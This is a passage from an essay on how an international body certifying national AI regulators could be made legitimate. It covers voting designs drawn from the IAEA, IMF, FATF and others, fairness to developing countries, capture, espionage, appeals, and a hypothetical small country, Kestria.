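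Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution needs more than the consent of governments to be legitimate, though governments often treat that consent as enough. Their reasons are that many governments do not represent their people and that a weak country can hardly refuse to join a body that controls its trade. They do presume that an institution is illegitimate if democracies that respect rights withhold their continuing consent. But even that consent gives no voice to people elsewhere who have to live with the rules, and a worldwide democracy is not feasible.

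They therefore propose three tests. The institution must not persistently violate basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better. And its conduct must roughly match its own rules and stated aims. A certifier would fail the third test, integrity, if it refused certificates to small countries without an AI regulator but gave one to the United States, which has no national regulator for frontier AI either.

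Outsiders may struggle to tell whether an institution passes these tests, but they can easily see whether it answers requests for information. Buchanan and Keohane would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds such information. For an AI certifier, the rule needs an exception for trade secrets and dangerous technical details, and the certifier should not be the only judge of what the exception covers.

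### Who writes the standard

A certifier can apply a standard impartially even if the standard is biased. Suppose the standard covers biological weapons in detail but does not cover models that work badly in most African languages. Honest auditors would then certify regulators that ignore a problem affecting hundreds of millions of people.

*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had little part in writing. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that talks on AI governance are legitimate only if these countries have an equal voice.

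Certification is harder to make legitimate because most of the people who know how to test a frontier model work in a few countries, many of them for the developers. Trager and colleagues want the standard-setters to stay in close contact with companies, regulators and academics so they can update the rules quickly. Specialists could reasonably draft the tests while all members decide which dangers the standard covers and how much risk is acceptable. The certifier could also publish drafts and answer objections before a vote, as many national regulators must. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting that procedure for international bodies.

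### How the board could vote

| Design | Example | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats for advanced states | IAEA | Expertise, and a reason for leading states to join | Equality among members |
| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Support from the largest economies | Poorer states can lose even when they are united |
| Consensus | FATF | Broad support for whatever passes | One member can protect an ally |
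| Equal chambers of interests | Forest Stewardship Council | Companies cannot outvote everyone else | Governments have no chamber |
| Private governance | ICANN, which manages internet names | Speed and distance from governments | Public oversight |

The IAEA's board has 35 members. The outgoing board gives seats to the ten states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology and to the leading state in any region not represented among those ten. The full membership elects the other 22. The reserved seats carry no veto, so in June 2025 the board could find Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3, even though China and Russia voted against. Trager and colleagues like this design because the seats can pass to new countries as technology spreads.

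Trager and colleagues mention weighting votes by GDP, which would give the United States about a quarter of the votes and China about a sixth. Weighting by AI computing capacity would give the United States about three-quarters, enough to settle every majority vote alone. Weighted votes can also create an implicit veto. The most important decisions at the IMF need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block them alone.

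Trager and colleagues note that consensus, though it sounds more equal, in practice favours powerful states, which can better withstand pressure to drop an objection. Consensus also makes it difficult to refuse certification. If each of 40 members has a 3 per cent chance of objecting to a refusal for its own political reasons, the chance that nobody objects is 0.97^40, or about 30 per cent.

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, gives equal votes to environmental, social and economic chambers, and each chamber divides its votes equally between richer and poorer countries. This prevents timber companies from dominating the assembly, but Greenpeace International still left in 2018 because it no longer thought the scheme reliably protected forests. ICANN works well technically, but governments can only advise its board, and many want more influence. Governments would probably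 tolerate an advisory role even less in a body that judges them.

The ozone treaty offers a better model for approving the standard. Since 1990, a vote to tighten its limits has needed a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. An AI body could require majorities among both frontier and non-frontier states. But if only the United States and China counted as frontier states, each would have a veto, because a majority of two requires both. Counting every country with very large data centres as a frontier state would avoid this.

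### Whether frontier states should have extra say

Trager and colleagues think extra influence for some states can be worth its cost in equity and legitimacy. Their reasoning, set out in full, is roughly this:

1. Most dangerous development happens in a few countries, so a certifier without them would miss most of the risk.
2. Those countries can afford to stay out.
3. They will stay out unless they can influence decisions about their companies and security more than other members can.
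4. Equal votes would not give them that influence.
5. Their absence would do more harm than unequal votes.

The concentration of AI developers is well documented, and trade restrictions are unlikely to force a superpower to join. It is less certain that frontier states would insist on extra votes. The United States and China both accept ICAO's audits without having extra votes there. ICAO's council reserves seats for the most important aviation states, but the other members vote on who fills them, and Russia lost its seat in 2022. However, the major powers agree more about aviation safety than about AI. Washington also currently objects to any global regulator, and a larger share of the votes would not address that objection.

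Unequal votes would leave most countries bound in practice by rules that others control. Buchanan and Keohane's partial reply is that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting alone than from powerful states dominating an institution. That is persuasive if the alternative is an American export ban with no criteria and no appeal, but less so if the new body lets 30 countries coordinate a ban that none of them would have imposed alone.

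Giving frontier states extra influence over the standard is easier to defend than giving them extra influence over certification decisions. The drafters need these states' technical knowledge, but having that knowledge does not entitle a state to vote on its own certification or that of its rivals.

### Fairness at the FATF

The FATF's 40 members set rules for about 200 jurisdictions, most of which take part only through regional bodies. Transparency International's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* cites critics who say that the FATF does not make clear how much influence those bodies have, and that richer countries still largely set the agenda.

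In early 2024, 12 of the 21 grey-listed jurisdictions were in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three Global North jurisdictions on the list in mid-2025. None of the 65 jurisdictions that the FATF listed between 2010 and 2020 belonged to the G7.

These figures do not prove that the assessors were biased, because even impartial assessors would find serious weaknesses in most of the least developed countries. The FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the assessed outcomes in those countries had received a low rating for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The better complaint is about the choice of countries to list, because a badly supervised bank in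 a tiny financial centre usually threatens the world less than a moderately well supervised one in London or New York.

The FATF has largely accepted that point. The FATF (2024) said it would no longer give priority to reviewing the least developed countries unless they posed a significant risk, and could give them two years to make progress first. It expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next cycle. By then, more than a third of the least developed countries had been on the grey list at some point (IFC Review, *A united front*). The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) rejects the charge that grey-listing is inherently unfair, citing the new criteria and the recent listing of Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco. In October 2026, members also agreed on tailored assessments for low-capacity countries (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action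 against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026). These reforms are sensible, but the most important ones came 24 years after the first list.

The FATF's rules have also hurt people they were not meant for. In 2021 the FATF acknowledged that banks were cutting off whole groups of customers and that some governments had used its standards to restrict charities. Two years later it narrowed its rule on charities. According to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the FATF now says that grey-listing does not require extra checks on every customer from a listed country, and that controls on Myanmar should not disrupt aid or remittances. These statements help only if banks follow them. A cloud company that feared a large fine might likewise drop every customer in an uncertified country, even if the certifier had asked it to check only the largest.

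### What poorer countries want in return

IT-Online reported that some governments ranked capacity-building first in the run-up to the UN's Global Dialogue. They do not necessarily care less about safety, since a regulator without trained staff can do little about it. But a body that only issued verdicts would give many of them little of what they asked for.

The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries, spoke jointly with China at the Dialogue. It wants help building regulators, universities and research centres more than it wants isolated training courses. It also asks for voluntary financing, technology transfer and room to make its own policies. The South Centre's seven demands include a global AI fund, national control over training data, and a part in designing safety evaluations. The South Centre also wants national rules to be compatible without being uniform. A certifier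 could allow for this by letting countries choose their own legal methods, as the 2023 design does.

Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from civil society groups, calls for "common but differentiated responsibilities". The phrase comes from environmental law, where all countries share a duty but richer ones do more. In certification, this principle would justify giving poorer countries more time, free assistance and a shorter list of questions. It would not justify weaker safety rules for large data centres in those countries, because a forbidden model is equally dangerous wherever it is trained.

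Countries would still disagree about human rights and trade even if each had an equal vote. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no mention of human rights in the Dialogue statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. A majority could therefore adopt a standard that ignored rights, which is why Buchanan and Keohane make respect for them a separate test. On trade, China's ambassador in Geneva said countries have a right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks* (2026)). Restricting trade with uncertified countries would limit that choice.

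The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the inclusiveness that makes the UN process legitimate also makes agreement harder. According to Trager and colleagues, clubs of like-minded countries can act sooner but have less legitimacy with everyone else. A small founding group could increase its legitimacy by publishing its drafts, funding comments from poorer countries and stating from the start how others can join.

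### Capture, espionage and political verdicts

Industry has captured a regulator when the regulator serves the companies it should control. CCIA (2026), an American technology industry association, asked for companies to take part in the Global Dialogue on an equal footing with governments. Equal footing is reasonable in a discussion but would be dangerous on a board that sets safety rules. Barring companies from the board would not be enough, because they can enter through national delegations. The research group InfluenceMap found that 31 per cent of national delegations at a 2017 meeting of the IMO's environmental committee included business representatives. An AI body should therefore require delegates to disclose who pays them, and should fund independent experts for countries that would otherwise rely on a company's staff. It should also finance itself from government contributions,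 since a body that depended on industry fees would be reluctant to offend the companies paying them.

Frontier states will probably stress the danger of espionage most. Trager and colleagues worry that auditors could learn a developer's algorithms, data methods or training settings, and that hackers could steal whatever the body stores. They would leave company inspections to national regulators, and they also point to how the IAEA handles national intelligence, with confidentiality agreements, access for only a few people, and penalties for leaks.

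Espionage can badly damage an inspecting body, as it did in Iraq. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Those inspectors, many on loan from governments, never returned. That December the UN replaced the organisation with one whose staff were UN employees. ICAO borrows many of its auditors from governments without much trouble, but an AI certifier should employ its own auditors for any visit that involves secret files.

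A verdict is political when it rewards a friend or punishes an enemy. Iran got some relief from the FATF's blacklist in 2016 during the rapprochement that followed its nuclear deal, according to RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*, and lost it in 2020 after failing to make the promised reforms. A commentary in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, accuses the FATF of visible bias for grey-listing Pakistan while sparing India. The two countries' controls may differ, so the comparison does not prove bias, but the suspicion is understandable because India's foreign minister told party colleagues in 2021 that his government had helped keep Pakistan on the list. Buchanan and Keohane cite stronger evidence of bias at the IMF, which in the 1990s systematically relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons.

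The best safeguard is to have a panel of salaried experts, rather than the board, decide each case. None of the experts could come from the country under review or a close rival, and the board could overturn a decision only by a large majority and with published reasons. Governments would still try to influence the panel, but they would have to do more of it openly.

### Reasons, appeals and turnover

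Unequal treatment is easier to spot when the certifier publishes its reasons. If it refuses one country because its regulator has only five evaluators and then certifies another with four, it should explain why in the second country's report. When the evidence is too sensitive to publish, the certifier could give the country the full reasons and publish a summary.

A country also needs someone outside the original panel to hear its appeal. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, because he had been given no proper chance to learn the case against him or contest it. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings. Since 2011, a name comes off the list 60 days after the ombudsperson recommends it, unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to keep it or a member refers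 the case to the Council. An AI certifier could adopt the same rule for appeals. If it offered no appeals, companies hurt by a refusal might persuade courts in member states to block the resulting restrictions.

Outside reviewers could examine the certifier's conduct. ICANN lets complainants challenge its board before an independent panel, which found in 2010 that the board had broken its own rules by rejecting an internet domain for pornography. The ruling was only advisory, but the board approved the domain the following year. For AI, reviewers could also send two teams to the same country without letting them confer. If such teams often disagreed, the certificates would be too unreliable to justify restricting trade.

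Staff turnover gives companies and governments less time to win influence over an auditor. Trager and colleagues suggest that the governing body elect staff to limited terms, with regional quotas. Limited terms are a good idea, but auditors who owe their jobs to governments' votes might hesitate to fail those governments. Open recruitment with regional targets would be safer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits most staff to seven years, which means replacing roughly a seventh of them every year. An AI certifier would find that expensive because specialists are scarce. Departing auditors would also know some companies' and governments' secrets, so the certifier would need strict rules about whom they may work for next.

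### A country with no AI industry

Kestria is another invented country. It has nine million people, no AI developer and about 400 AI chips, most of them in universities. If all 400 were H100s, they would need about two years to do 10^25 operations. Kestria's hospitals use an American model to help read scans, and its software companies depend on American coding agents. Suppose the United States belongs to the certifying body, and the body refuses Kestria a certificate because Kestria has no AI regulator. Members then stop selling Kestria access to their most capable models.

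This would be a serious loss. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) points out that many countries depend on AI that they neither develop nor fully control. American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, according to a RAND analysis cited by Third World Network. Kestria also could not quickly build the missing regulator. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) describes regulators in much larger Southeast Asian countries who cannot evaluate a frontier model.

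The refusal fails Buchanan and Keohane's test of benefit, because Kestria was not about to build a dangerous model. The ban might also reduce safety. An American provider can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them, but Kestrians who lost that service could download a Chinese model whose safeguards they can remove. The refusal also punishes patients because Kestria lacks an agency, even though that agency would have had no developer to supervise. A seat on the board and a well-written explanation would not fix these faults, but an appeal might if the reviewers could judge whether the penalty fitted the risk.

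A better rule would skip the questions that do not apply to Kestria, as ICAO's auditors do in aviation. Kestria would have to name a contact point for incidents, report any large chip purchase and agree to a full assessment before anyone built a large data centre there. In return, it would get a limited certificate, help training staff and continued access to finished models.

The answer changes if a foreign developer plans a site in Kestria with 100,000 chips, perhaps to escape stricter rules at home. Kestria would then need a regulator able to supervise the site. If Kestria was offered help and still refused to create one, members could fairly block the chips, even though Kestria would lose the investment. They should still let its hospitals keep the model that reads their scans, because cutting it off would not make the data centre safer.
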